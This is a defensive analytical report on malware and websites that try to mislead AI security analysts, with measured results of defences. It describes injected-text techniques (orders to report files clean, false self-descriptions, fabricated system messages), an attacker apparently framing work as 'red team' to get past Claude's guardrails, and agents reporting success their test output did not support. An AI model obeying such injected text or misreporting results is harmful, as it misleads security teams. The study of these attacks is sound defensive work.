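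Malware has long detected sandboxes by inspecting its surroundings as it runs. Usually, though, the sandbox records the program's behaviour and a model reads the record later on another machine, so the program may notice the sandbox but has no contact with the model. An AI agent is more exposed if it runs the program itself, because some of the agent's software may be on the same machine, or if it contacts a server the attacker controls, because the server receives its requests.

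ESET compares GuardBreaker's comment with other recent malware from UAC-0099, which checked whether analysts' tools were running. Both measures suggest that the group plans for analysis, but only the check gives the malware information about a particular machine. macOS.Gaslight's imitation of a harness likewise shows what its author expected, not that the program had detected anything.

None of the published cases shows captured malware identifying an AI analyst, though such malware may exist without researchers having found or reported it. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) found in laboratory tests that sandboxes lack traces of AI software that some real machines carry. The missing traces would reveal a sandbox, but not whether an AI is analysing the malware.

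### Websites that treat agents differently

When an AI analyst opens a suspicious link, the website can try to recognise the analyst. Showing different visitors different pages is called cloaking, and spammers have used it against search engines for about two decades. People who clicked on a search result could see that the page was not what the search engine had described, but a person who relies on an AI agent usually sees only the agent's answer.

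*A Whole New World* (September 2025) proposed a conceptual attack in which a site would recognise AI agents and show a malicious page only to them. A month later, the security company SPLX demonstrated a simple form of cloaking in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). Its own test sites served OpenAI's Atlas browser, ChatGPT and Perplexity different pages from those they served ordinary browsers.

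Those demonstrations leave open whether a site can recognise an agent that tries to pass as a person. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six AI web agents to test sites protected by various anti-bot measures. Some agents got past every measure, yet the researchers could tell all six from human visitors and from one another. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise. But the human baseline came from the researchers' own computers, so agents may be harder to tell from the full variety of real visitors.

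Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often popular sites already treat agents differently. They requested each page as a browser and again with a declared AI identity, keeping everything else the same. They also made extra browser requests to correct for how much each page changes by itself. Without this correction, they would have counted 7.2% of sites as treating two identical browsers differently.

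Across 4,705 sites, a visitor calling itself ChatGPT's page fetcher got the same page as a browser on 74%, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most of the alterations had little to do with AI, since an invented research bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites showed agents text that was addressed to AI systems and not shown to browsers. Three of these texts accompanied technical documentation, and the fourth was on a news site that served AI agents a bank's sponsored copy. The researchers described none of the four as malicious.

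Most of the refusals happened because the visitor could not prove its identity. When Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had been denied to their imitation of it, it retrieved 77% of them.

These results suggest that an AI analyst on the ordinary web is more likely to miss a page than to read a false one. They are much weaker evidence about criminal sites, which seldom appear among the 10,000 most popular domains. The researchers also could not send requests from an AI company's addresses, so they would mostly have missed cloaking aimed only at verified agents. They recommend that AI answer engines also fetch pages as a browser would and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. An AI analyst could do the same with suspicious links, although a site that recognises both visits as automated could serve the same false page both times.

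### Decoy servers that recognise attacking agents

Defenders have studied the reverse problem by building decoy servers that identify AI agents that attack them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early one, which used injected text and other tests to distinguish AI agents from ordinary bots and people.

Injected text seems to have become less useful for this purpose. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a published injection that asked attacking agents to name their model. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its real name, and every agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it.

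Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoys that recognise agents from their normal interactions with a service. The defender sees only what reaches the server, not the agent's conversation or its machine. Two of the decoys identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs by combining what the agents declared about themselves with how they behaved, compared with about 7% for guessing. Using behaviour alone, they were right in 45% and 54% of runs. Another decoy identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

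Telling agents to lie about their identity only partly concealed it. In a test with six models, the accuracy of their declarations dropped from 95% to 8%, but the accuracy of identifying them by behaviour fell only from 81% to 77%. A small deployment on the internet has also recorded real attack attempts, including one by an agent that a decoy identified as DeepSeek-V4.1, a model outside the original 15.

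An attacker's server could presumably recognise an AI analyst in a similar way, but this is an inference. The decoys gave attacking agents a reason to keep interacting by offering something they were looking for. An analyst checking a link may make only a few requests and has no need to cooperate with the server. Pasquini and colleagues could also compare each visitor's behaviour with recordings of every candidate model, which an attacker would first have to collect.

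Fayolle and colleagues' results suggest that recognising some kind of AI agent can take much less interaction. But that agent may not work for a security team; it could be a shopper's assistant. A server also cannot recognise an analyst that never contacts it. As Quintero and colleagues described it, VirusTotal's Code Insight reads a digest of the file in a single call, so it would not contact the attacker's server.

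### Criminals' private antivirus tests

Attackers can rehearse without contacting the real analyst, and criminals have rehearsed this way against antivirus software for years. But legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with antivirus companies, so a criminal who tests new malware on one may give defenders their first copy.

Private services removed this risk. Scan4you, which ran from at least 2009 until 2016, charged a fee to check whether antivirus products would detect a file and promised not to share the file. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the service had at least thousands of users at its height. It could also connect directly to other criminal software, and the developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4you's checks into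 the toolkit. Another customer used the service to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States.

The security company Trend Micro began studying Scan4you in 2012 and passed some of its findings to the FBI. The FBI extradited its two main suspects, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs, after their arrest in Latvia in 2017. A jury convicted Bondars the following year, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The court set the loss at $20.5 billion. That figure doesn't measure what rehearsal added, because some of the malware would have caused damage without rehearsal.

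The market survived the prosecution. On 27 May 2025, authorities seized four domains and their server in an operation with the Dutch and Finnish police. The seized sites offered antivirus testing and "crypting", which disguises malware so that antivirus programs struggle to detect it. One was AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest services of its kind, The Record reported. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the services were for, and court documents link the services to known ransomware groups.

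Shutting down a service makes rehearsal harder for criminals who can't build their own test system, but it does little against a group that can install the security products itself.

### An AI-run laboratory for evasion

In June 2026, the security company Sophos described a group that had done this with the help of AI. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* reports that the group used virtual machines to test malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. These products monitor computers for signs of an attack. Several AI agents helped to write the tools, run tests and document the results. One of them, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others.

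The agents also took techniques to try from published security research. The project produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques. Sophos links the work to known ransomware and data theft operations. It thinks the attacker probably described the work as a "red team" project, meaning an authorised simulated attack, to get around Claude's guardrails.

The agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success after repeated revisions. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support these reports. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, said that hallucination, a model's tendency to invent things, probably contributed to the discrepancy. The reported success rate is therefore poor evidence of how well the malware worked. An attacker who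 delegates rehearsal to AI agents also risks believing a false report and using malware that the defender's product will catch.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* stresses that humans still reviewed the work at each turn and that the malware itself contained no AI. Sophos (2026) later concluded that AI let this attacker, which it tracks as STAC6994, test techniques much faster than a human developer could, but that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack remains limited.

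Sophos discovered the rehearsal after an unfamiliar computer appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts from a folder of test files. Modern security products often send reports to their makers, so testing malware against a live copy can expose it, just as uploading it to a legitimate scanner does.

Sophos's finding concerns conventional security products. It does not show anyone rehearsing against an AI analyst, though a group that can automate tests against those products could probably automate tests against an AI analyst too.

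### What shared models give an attacker

Many AI analysts run on a few widely available models, which an attacker can also rent or download. This should make rehearsal easier and its results more likely to carry over to a real target. This is an inference from other evidence, because the experiments described so far did not directly test how well an attack rehearsed on one company's analyst works on another's.

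Feedback greatly raised the attacker's success rate in the code review study by Mitropoulos and colleagues, but it came from the same reviewer the attacker was trying to mislead. An attacker who rehearses gets feedback from a substitute, which may differ from the real target in its instructions, evidence, tools and model version.

Rehearsing against a poor substitute for the target AI analyst can badly mislead an attacker, just as Pandey and Bhujang's simulator gave a misleading picture of how plain commands would work. Even using the right model may not be enough, since Cohen got different outcomes from Gemini's chatbot and its API.

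Keeping the developer's prompt private probably helps less than it might seem. Choi and colleagues, and Pandey and Bhujang, assumed attackers who did not know the prompt, and in both studies false information still changed most of the verdicts of at least one model. The rest of the harness may be harder to reproduce. The harnesses that Pasquini and colleagues tested alter and shorten tool output in different ways before the model reads it, so the same model can receive different evidence from the same file. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the same two models also produced very different results when the programs, the task and the presentation of the evidence changed.

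Using several models gives the attacker more to rehearse against. If a text misleads each of two models 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, it misleads both only 9% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%. Real models probably fall in between. The false identity that Choi and colleagues tested produced benign verdicts on Windows files from only one of three models, whereas the false claims about a website's purpose that Koide and colleagues tested misled all four models on more than half of the pages. A second model also adds cost, and adds false alarms if either model alone can flag a file.

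Changing model versions can stop a rehearsed attack from working, sometimes without the attacker finding out. But it can also make the defender's own tests out of date, and a new version may be easier to mislead in some respects. Frequent changes therefore help only if the defender tests each version.

A security team that hosts its own model avoids a commercial provider's guardrails, but if it uses a public model unchanged, an attacker can run an exact copy and test against it as often as hardware allows, without any provider seeing the tests. The provider of a commercial model might notice such tests, though STAC6994's use of Claude shows that attackers can still get a lot of work done before the provider notices.

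## Which defensive lessons carried over, and what they achieved

Defenders cannot stop attackers from testing files in private, but they can limit what a well-tested file achieves. From earlier work on sandboxes, intrusion detectors and spam filters, they learned to keep the system that judges a sample out of the sample's reach, compare the sample's behaviour under different conditions, treat a missing result as unknown, count an attempt at evasion as evidence, and never rely on one detector. Each rule has a counterpart for AI analysts, although some work much better than others.

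### Telling the model to distrust the file

Ether kept its monitoring software outside the malware's operating system. An AI analyst can't be fully isolated this way, because it has to read text the attacker wrote. Developers therefore usually start with a warning in the prompt.

Choi and colleagues warned Gemini 2.5 Pro that attackers control a file's strings, section names and metadata, and told it to verify any claims a file contains about itself. They ran the 35 malicious Windows files carrying the false identity with and without this warning. Benign verdicts fell from 29 without the warning to 15 with it. The main experiment, an earlier run without the warning, had produced 30. No file's verdict was worse with the warning, and nine more files received a malicious verdict.

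A short warning halved the most serious kind of failure, but 43% of the files still passed as benign. The test included only malicious files, so it can't show whether the warning would also make the model flag genuine security software as malicious.

Pandey and Bhujang compared an unprotected model with three protected set-ups. All three put the log fields inside tags and warned the model not to trust the text in them. One also filtered out suspicious phrases before the model read the log, and another restricted the model's answer to a few fixed options. The third column below averages their published rates for the two kinds of attack text that worked best on the unprotected model.

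| Protection | Average success, all text and tasks | Average success, false authority and forged structure | False authority, when labelling | Forged structure, when summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% | 68% | 96% |
| Tags and warning | 17.3% | 33.2% | 15% | 75% |
| Tags, warning and phrase filter | 13.2% | 22.5% | 22% | 27% |
| Tags, warning and restricted answers | 11.8% | 23.5% | 33% | 38% |

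The overall average understates the remaining risk because it includes plain and disguised commands, which rarely worked even without protection. Against false authority and forged structure, the best set-ups still failed more than a fifth of the time. Restricted answers have the lowest overall average only because they stopped nearly all of the few plain commands that had worked.

Restricting the answers also made false claims of authority more effective. They succeeded on 33% of labels, compared with 15% when the model had only the tags and the warning, a gap well outside the margin of error. Pandey and Bhujang note that the restriction applies after the model has read the false claim, so it can stop the model from writing a misleading sentence but not from making a wrong choice. That explains why the restriction failed to help. To explain the increase, they suggest that having fewer options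 tipped more decisions towards benign, but they did not test this.

### Isolating the judgment

Instructions did even worse against an adaptive attacker. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested several defences on four vulnerability detectors. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained for the task, Vul-RAG compares code with records of past vulnerabilities, and VulTrial has several agents debate each case. The table shows the share of previously detected vulnerabilities that the attacker hid with comments.

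| Protection | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Instruction to judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate judgment of the code alone | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

Only Vul-RAG improved much with the instructions. The detectors often labeled a comment untrusted and cited the policy, but still treated the comment's claim as true.

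In the last set-up, the detector first judged the code in a separate call with all comments removed. It then saw the comments along with its earlier judgment. This protected VulnLLM-R completely but hardly helped VulTrial, where one agent's job is to defend the code. That agent could use the attacker's comment to argue that the first judgment was a mistake. Isolation therefore works only if later steps can't easily overturn the isolated result. A cautious design would let later steps add findings but remove them only with outside evidence.

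Wu and Nita-Rotaru's most effective defence was a separate model that checked each comment against the visible code and deleted any that the code could not confirm. After this filtering, the misleading comments succeeded only 0.4% to 2.8% of the time, depending on the detector.

These rates are not comparable with those in the table. The attacker had 111 vulnerabilities to hide from Vul-RAG, so hiding just one would give a rate of 0.9%. The 0.4% rate must therefore be per comment, and the attacker had ten kinds of comment to try on each vulnerability. If the tries were independent, rates of 0.4% to 2.8% per comment would hide about 4% to 25% of the vulnerabilities. The attacker had also written the comments for unfiltered detectors. An attacker who adapted to the filter might do better, since the filter is itself a language model reading the attacker's text. Even so, filtering looks much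 more promising than instructions.

### Making the check a separate task

Liu and Gao tried to make models check false assurances in static-analysis notes by presenting each assurance as a claim to verify. This raised a DeepSeek model's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose the method. On 192 new pairs of functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

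They then moved the checking into a separate call, in which the model compared each claim in the notes with the code and quoted the line that confirmed or contradicted it. A second call reviewed the function, using the confirmed claims and a list of the contradicted ones. In a single test on 300 unseen pairs, with the hypotheses fixed in advance, detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. Accuracy with true notes did not change. For a second model, Qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which again could be chance.

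The DeepSeek model could check most claims when that was its only task. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so it is risky to let such a check dismiss an alarm in a pipeline.

Ordinary software can make some checks more reliably than the model can. Choi and colleagues propose verifying a program's digital signature, comparing the name on the certificate with the vendor the program claims to come from, and checking its file name, size and version against that vendor's real products. The evidence builder would then mark each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted before the model sees it. They did not test this. It should work well against a false identity, because an attacker can't produce a valid signature by adding strings. But a lot of harmless software is unsigned, so an unverified claim doesn't prove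 that a program is malicious.

The check also has to examine the right thing. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the study by Mitropoulos and colleagues, describes a case in which CodeRabbit searched the code for a safety function, found its name in a comment, and accepted code that never called it. A tool that parsed the code and ignored comments would have avoided this error.

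### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form. Databases can block this attack by keeping commands and user input apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models may never get equally complete protection.

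David C therefore recommends designing the system so that a misled model can do little damage. One simple rule is that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. The article credits Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on this kind of design. Wu and Nita-Rotaru describe the approach as keeping the trusted control flow (the decisions about what happens next) separate from the values a model produces.

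When an AI analyst can use tools, trusted software can decide which ones may run, so that a command hidden in a malware sample can't start a tool the software hasn't approved. But the model still bases its verdict on the sample, and a false description there can change the verdict without breaking any rule about who may issue commands. This restriction therefore protects the defender's systems from a misled analyst better than it protects the analyst's judgment.

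Governments have given similar advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), warns that AI agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. Later that month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised security teams to verify AI output against evidence and to require human approval for high-impact actions. AI should act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible.

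The advice is sensible, but closing an alert as harmless can seem minor and reversible, even though nobody may look at it again. The directorate's own example of AI triage is a platform that suppresses false alarms and shows analysts the most important incidents, with no mention of checking the suppressed alerts. Teams should treat dismissing a serious alert as a high-impact action, or at least have people review a random sample of dismissals.

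### Removing comments or reading the code twice

The evidence seems to conflict on whether developers should delete comments to keep them from misleading a model. Thornton advises against deleting them, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found that removing the attacker's text was very effective.

Thornton tested four defences on programs with misleading comments. The first deleted all comments. The second reviewed each program with and without comments and kept every finding from either pass. The third warned the model about suspicious comments, and the fourth gave it the findings of conventional static-analysis tools.

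| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Perplexity Sonar Pro | Overall | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete comments | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
| Two passes | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Warning about comments | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |
| Static-analysis findings | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |

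Thornton compares these scores with 92.5% detection without a defence, but the comparison is unreliable. The warning recovered none of the earlier misses, so it could not have raised detection to 95.1% on the same programs. The number of evaluations implies about 290 program versions per model for each defence, whereas the undefended test used at most 100. Comparing the defences with one another is safer.

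When misleading comments were deleted, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, which was also its rate on the original programs without comments. Thornton concludes, mainly from this drop, that deleting comments hurt weaker models. But the deletion only removed the four-point gain DeepSeek had shown with misleading comments, which was small enough to be chance. Accurate comments may still help a weaker model. DeepSeek found 92% of the vulnerabilities with them, although they included explicit warnings about the vulnerabilities.

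Removing text could help much more in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, because their adaptive attacker had got 32 of 33 vulnerable changes accepted. Removing only the change description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Also removing the commit message (a shorter note attached to the change) and the code comments restored it in another 12. The reviewers had accepted the remaining four changes even without misleading text.

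The two studies are therefore compatible. Deleting comments helps when they mislead the model, and otherwise only removes information. Defenders rarely know in advance whether the comments are misleading, but they can avoid the choice by having the model read the code twice, once without the comments, so they can't mislead it, and once with them, in case they help. This doubles the number of model calls, and keeping every finding from both passes also keeps every false alarm. Thornton's benchmark had no safe programs, so it cannot show how many false alarms there would be.

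This is close to what BareCloud did when it ran malware in several environments and compared the results. A verdict that changes when the comments are removed is a warning sign in itself, and a pipeline could send such cases to a person. The method also shares BareCloud's weakness. If the model misses a vulnerability in both passes, as it did with the last four changes, there is no difference to detect.

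### Treating silence as unknown

A quiet sandbox run does not show that a program is safe, and Cohen applies the same rule to an AI analyst's refusal to examine one. This rule carries over almost unchanged because it applies to the harness around the model and does not depend on making the model harder to mislead.

Breaking the rule may be especially dangerous with malware. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" and "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests. Evidence from malware is full of such words. If models follow the same pattern in triage, a harness that treats refusals as clean results will tend to pass files with some of the most incriminating evidence.

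### Counting an evasion attempt as evidence

Cohen also recommends treating text written to manipulate an analyst as a sign that the file is suspicious. Some experimental evidence supports showing the model a failed deception instead of deleting it. During development, Liu and Gao tried both with the DeepSeek model. Detection rose by 6 points when they withheld the claims that the code contradicted, and by 13 when they listed those claims as contradicted. The test was exploratory, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the result is consistent with how Claude Opus 4.7 used the false identity as evidence against some of Choi and colleagues' files.

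Such evidence can't help with malware that isn't designed to mislead the analyst. Thornton's warning about suspicious comments corrected none of the 57 misses, probably because the comments had not caused them.

Recognising the text is also difficult. David C cautions against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. This objection is weaker when a phrase list only raises an alarm, because a file whose instruction the list misses still goes through the rest of the analysis. However, a team may mistakenly treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a file contains no such text.

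Legitimate code comments can look just like an attacker's false assurances. Wu and Nita-Rotaru note that programmers often write comments explaining why a warning from an analysis tool is a false alarm, or stating a guarantee that another part of the program provides.

Injected text should be judged by whether it makes sense in the particular file. A collection of test attacks from a publisher with a valid signature has an obvious reason to mention malicious instructions. A script presented as a prime number generator has no such obvious reason, and if it opens a remote connection, the contradiction is much stronger evidence than the wording. Injected text should therefore usually send a file for closer examination, without deciding the verdict by itself.

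### Using more than one detector

Thornton's best result, 96.9% detection, came from combining a language model with static-analysis tools. The tools' output showed the model where to look, and it found 27 of the 57 vulnerabilities missed earlier. However, Thornton had confirmed that static analysis could detect every vulnerability in the benchmark. In real code, the tools also miss vulnerabilities, and the model would get no hint about those. When Liu and Gao gave models true notes about real functions, overall accuracy rose by only about two points, which could be due to chance.

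A second detector can also mislead the first. In Liu and Gao's experiments, false assurances reduced detection, but false alarms did not. A model can therefore investigate a tool's warnings, but it should check the tool's assurances before accepting them. Including "the scanner found a problem on this line" in a prompt is safer than including "the scanner found no problem".

Simple rules can be useful because persuasion does not affect them. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the adaptive attacker got all but one of its changes accepted. The exception contained a well-known dangerous function call, which CodeRabbit flagged on every attempt, however the attacker described it.

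The same change to a file may still weaken different kinds of detector. After Choi and colleagues added the false identity, Windows Defender, a conventional scanner, no longer detected 10 of the 39 files it had previously caught. The false identity misled the language model, but Defender missed the files because the added material changed features that its signatures and other rules relied on.

What the detectors must agree on also matters. The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the international guidance on AI agents lists "consensus controls", which require several agents to agree before the system acts. If two detectors must agree before a file is blocked, an attacker needs to mislead only one of them. Triage should therefore require agreement to dismiss a file.

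### Lessons that transfer poorly

Hiding the analysis system, which took up much of the work on sandboxes, matters less for an AI analyst that only reads files.

Putting false signs of a sandbox on ordinary computers has no good counterpart as a defense against injected text either. The text does not react to its surroundings the way evasive malware does, and the attacker loses little by including it in every copy of the malware, even where no AI will read it.

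Frequent retraining helped spam filters, but it is also harder to do with AI analysts. Security teams have few examples of text aimed at these analysts, and a team that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it. The team can update its own filters and rules, but these will mostly catch text that somebody has already found.

### One illustrative day

An example shows how these measures combine. Suppose a service receives 1,000 malicious files in one day, and 20 of them contain injected text. If the text steers the AI analyst 35% of the time, the rate Talos reported for the best captured technique, and every steered answer dismisses the file, the service misses 20 × 0.35 = 7 files because of injected text. The figure of 20 is assumed and probably high, given how few such files researchers have found.

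Ordinary mistakes would probably matter more. A model that misses 5% of the other 980 malicious files would let through another 49. At the 30% miss rate that Choi and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro on unmodified files, it would let through 294.

Now add a second detector that also misses 35% of the 20 files, and dismiss a file only if both detectors do. The expected number of missed files is:

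20 × [p² + r × p × (1 − p)]

Here p is 0.35, and r is the correlation between the two detectors' mistakes. The correlation is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same files.

| Correlation between mistakes | Files missed on average |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 (identical) | 7.0 |

An independent detector would catch four or five of the seven missed files, while one with a correlation of 0.5 would catch about two. The published experiments do not give a general value for the correlation, so a team would have to estimate it by running both detectors on the same manipulated files.

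The second detector also creates work. If 9,000 harmless files arrive in a day and it wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts have up to 90 more files to review. At an assumed ten minutes each, that takes up to 15 hours. This is a lot of work to catch a few files with injected text, but the same detector could also catch many of the ordinary misses.

Refusals could take even more time. At the 34.3% refusal rate in Campbell and colleagues' study, 343 of the 1,000 malicious files would need another check. At ten minutes each, those checks would take about 57 hours, or a full day's work for seven analysts. If automated tools could settle nine out of ten of these files, the remaining 34 would take a little under six hours. A newer model that refused only 1% of the 1,000 files would leave ten to check, which would take 100 minutes.

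If seven of the 20 files caused a refusal instead of a benign verdict, a harness that let files without a verdict through would miss all seven, while one that held them for review would add 70 minutes to the analysts' day.

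## What the record supports as a forecast

Most predictions about attacks on AI analysts draw on the history of sandboxes, and one is specific enough to score. In its June 2025 article on Skynet, Check Point Research wrote that sandboxes had led to hundreds of evasion techniques and that AI analysts would lead to hundreds more. It expected the attempts to grow in number and sophistication. The forecast has no deadline and doesn't define a technique. It refers to "attempted" evasion, so a technique counts even if it fails.

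### Techniques and samples since June 2025

The number of techniques depends on how finely one divides them. Skynet's six checks for virtual machines look for a total of 17 names and values, so one person might count six techniques and another 17. Injected text is even easier to overcount. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) recommends labelling attacks by the attacker's intent, because a model can turn many different sentences into the same action.

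*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports about 15,300 injected texts, collected from web pages rather than malware. Counting texts that share most of their words as one leaves only 363 templates, or about 42 texts per template. Because the templates still separate texts by wording, the number of distinct aims is probably much smaller than 363.

The published malware texts have four aims: a clean verdict, a refusal, exhaustion, and doubt about the session. Counting the means as well as the aim gives about seven techniques:

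- an order to report a clean result (Skynet)
- a false description of the file (FRUITSHELL)
- thousands of repetitive reassuring comments (the script Cloudflare found)
- forbidden subject matter (Hades and GuardBreaker)
- a string meant to stop one company's product (Shai-Hulud)
- repetition that fills the context window (the npm package)
- fabricated system messages (macOS.Gaslight)

Researchers have published six techniques since Check Point's article, not counting Skynet's instruction, which the article was about. The other malware families in the Talos collection might add a few. Methods that exist only in experiments would add more, probably dozens rather than hundreds, unless each wording counts as a separate technique.

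Check Point's forecast was about techniques, so scoring it by the number of samples would make it look far more accurate than it is. Fetterman counted 84 samples, which looks much closer to the forecast's "hundreds", but they belong to four families, and Talos began collecting five months before Check Point made the forecast.

After 17 months, Check Point has been right about the direction, but its number has been far too high. Its starting point may also have been too high. Maffia and colleagues tried to cover every publicly documented technique for evading dynamic analysis and counted 53. Thirteen years had passed since the first attempt to classify such techniques, so the list had grown by about four a year at most. Six new techniques in 17 months is also about four a year. One list may count as several techniques what the other counts as one, and a rate measured over such a short period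 could easily change. But if it held, reaching 200 techniques would take almost 50 years.

### From collected files to real computers

The number of files in a public collection is weak evidence of how many of them were used in attacks. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI. It found 12 of them, or 3%, in records from its customers' computers, and about 15 to 20 among the files that customers' firewalls and security software had sent for analysis.

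Unit 42 sorted the samples that never appeared on customers' computers into three categories. The largest was demonstration code, some of which attacked only the machine it ran on or demanded that ransom be sent to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money. Another came from organisations testing their own defences, often by uploading the same file several times. The last was ordinary malware with a well-known AI company or product in its file name, which is dangerous to anyone who opens it but is not a new kind of attack.

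Most of the 12 files were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, whose author had probably used a language model to write some of the code. Unit 42 included another file because it had arrived alongside AI-themed bait. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as containing text written for an AI analyst. A small number of files can still mean many attacks, since a single fake recipe application reached more than 50 organisations.

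The 3% is the share of AI-related samples that reached these customers, not the share of infections that involve AI. Palo Alto Networks says its products blocked all 12 of those samples. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month of Check Point's forecast, so the study cannot show whether the forecast came true. It is better evidence of how a collection fills up with files that no criminal ever used.

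More recent cases support the same conclusion. Sophos tagged 86 customer incidents between July 2025 and June 2026 as involving AI, but after reviewing each one it confirmed only 34 as genuine hostile use. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes a similar problem in published claims. Four reports between July and November 2025 announced a "first-ever" AI attack of some kind, but one of the programs, PromptLock, came from an academic paper. Recorded Future also describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. Google saw real attackers using it, but some copies could come from authorised tests.

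### Nuisance or false evidence

Fetterman's assessment supports the more reassuring forecast. He calls injected text "cheap to add but inconsistently impactful" and argues that defenders can always detect it. On this view, attackers will keep adding such text because doing so takes little effort. It will sometimes work but will often expose the malware.

The ALIBI experiments support a less reassuring forecast. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models increasingly reject crude commands, but they argue that the same models may still accept a plausible false description of a program. If so, attackers whose commands fail will turn to false evidence, and better models may not solve the problem. They showed that this can work on one model, but did not predict how many attackers would try it. They conclude that trusting a file's description of itself is unsafe, not that AI malware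 analysis is useless.

Both forecasts could be partly right, since most injected text could remain a nuisance while a few capable groups use false evidence successfully. SentinelLABS expects more malware to target AI analysts as their use becomes routine, which fits either forecast.

The captured cases also don't show a clear move from commands to false evidence. FRUITSHELL's false description came before Skynet's command, and GuardBreaker's weapons request came after macOS.Gaslight's fabricated messages.

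### What the history of sandboxes favours

Malware authors have long copied existing techniques. Maffia and colleagues point out that public descriptions of evasion techniques let people without much expertise use them, and that Al-Khaser, a public toolkit, contained working examples of all the known ones. The nine scripts with FRUITSHELL's comment are another example of copying. Copying supports the nuisance forecast, because defenders can easily search for text they have already seen. False evidence is harder to reuse, because a description that suits one program may contradict what another does, and the contradiction can help the defender. Choi and colleagues also chose not to publish their attack code.

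Adoption was also slow. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) found that evasive malware became only 12% more common over ten years, although the techniques changed a great deal. Maffia and colleagues found a somewhat faster rise over a shorter period. Both results suggest that text aimed at AI analysts will spread gradually. The change in techniques is less reassuring, because a steady total can hide a shift from commands to false evidence.

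The evidence on abandoned checks supports both forecasts. TechCentral.ie's *Symantec* (2014) reported that the security company ran 200,000 malware samples its customers had submitted since 2012, and only 18% stopped when they detected a virtual machine. That one figure doesn't show a decline, but according to SecurityWeek, Symantec believed many malware authors had dropped the check because it kept malware off virtual machines worth infecting and made the program look suspicious.

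Unlike sandbox evasion, injected text doesn't lose attackers any victims, since it doesn't stop the malware from running anywhere. But it can arouse suspicion, as evasion does. If injected commands regularly lead defenders to a file, attackers have a reason to drop them, and some may switch to false evidence that is harder to recognise. The nuisance forecast could therefore be right about today's text, and that could help make the other forecast come true.

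False evidence has a precedent too. SecurityWeek mentions malware that sent out false data when it detected a virtual machine, either to confuse researchers or to trick automated systems. A false description doesn't require the malware to detect a virtual machine first.

### Where the analogy fails

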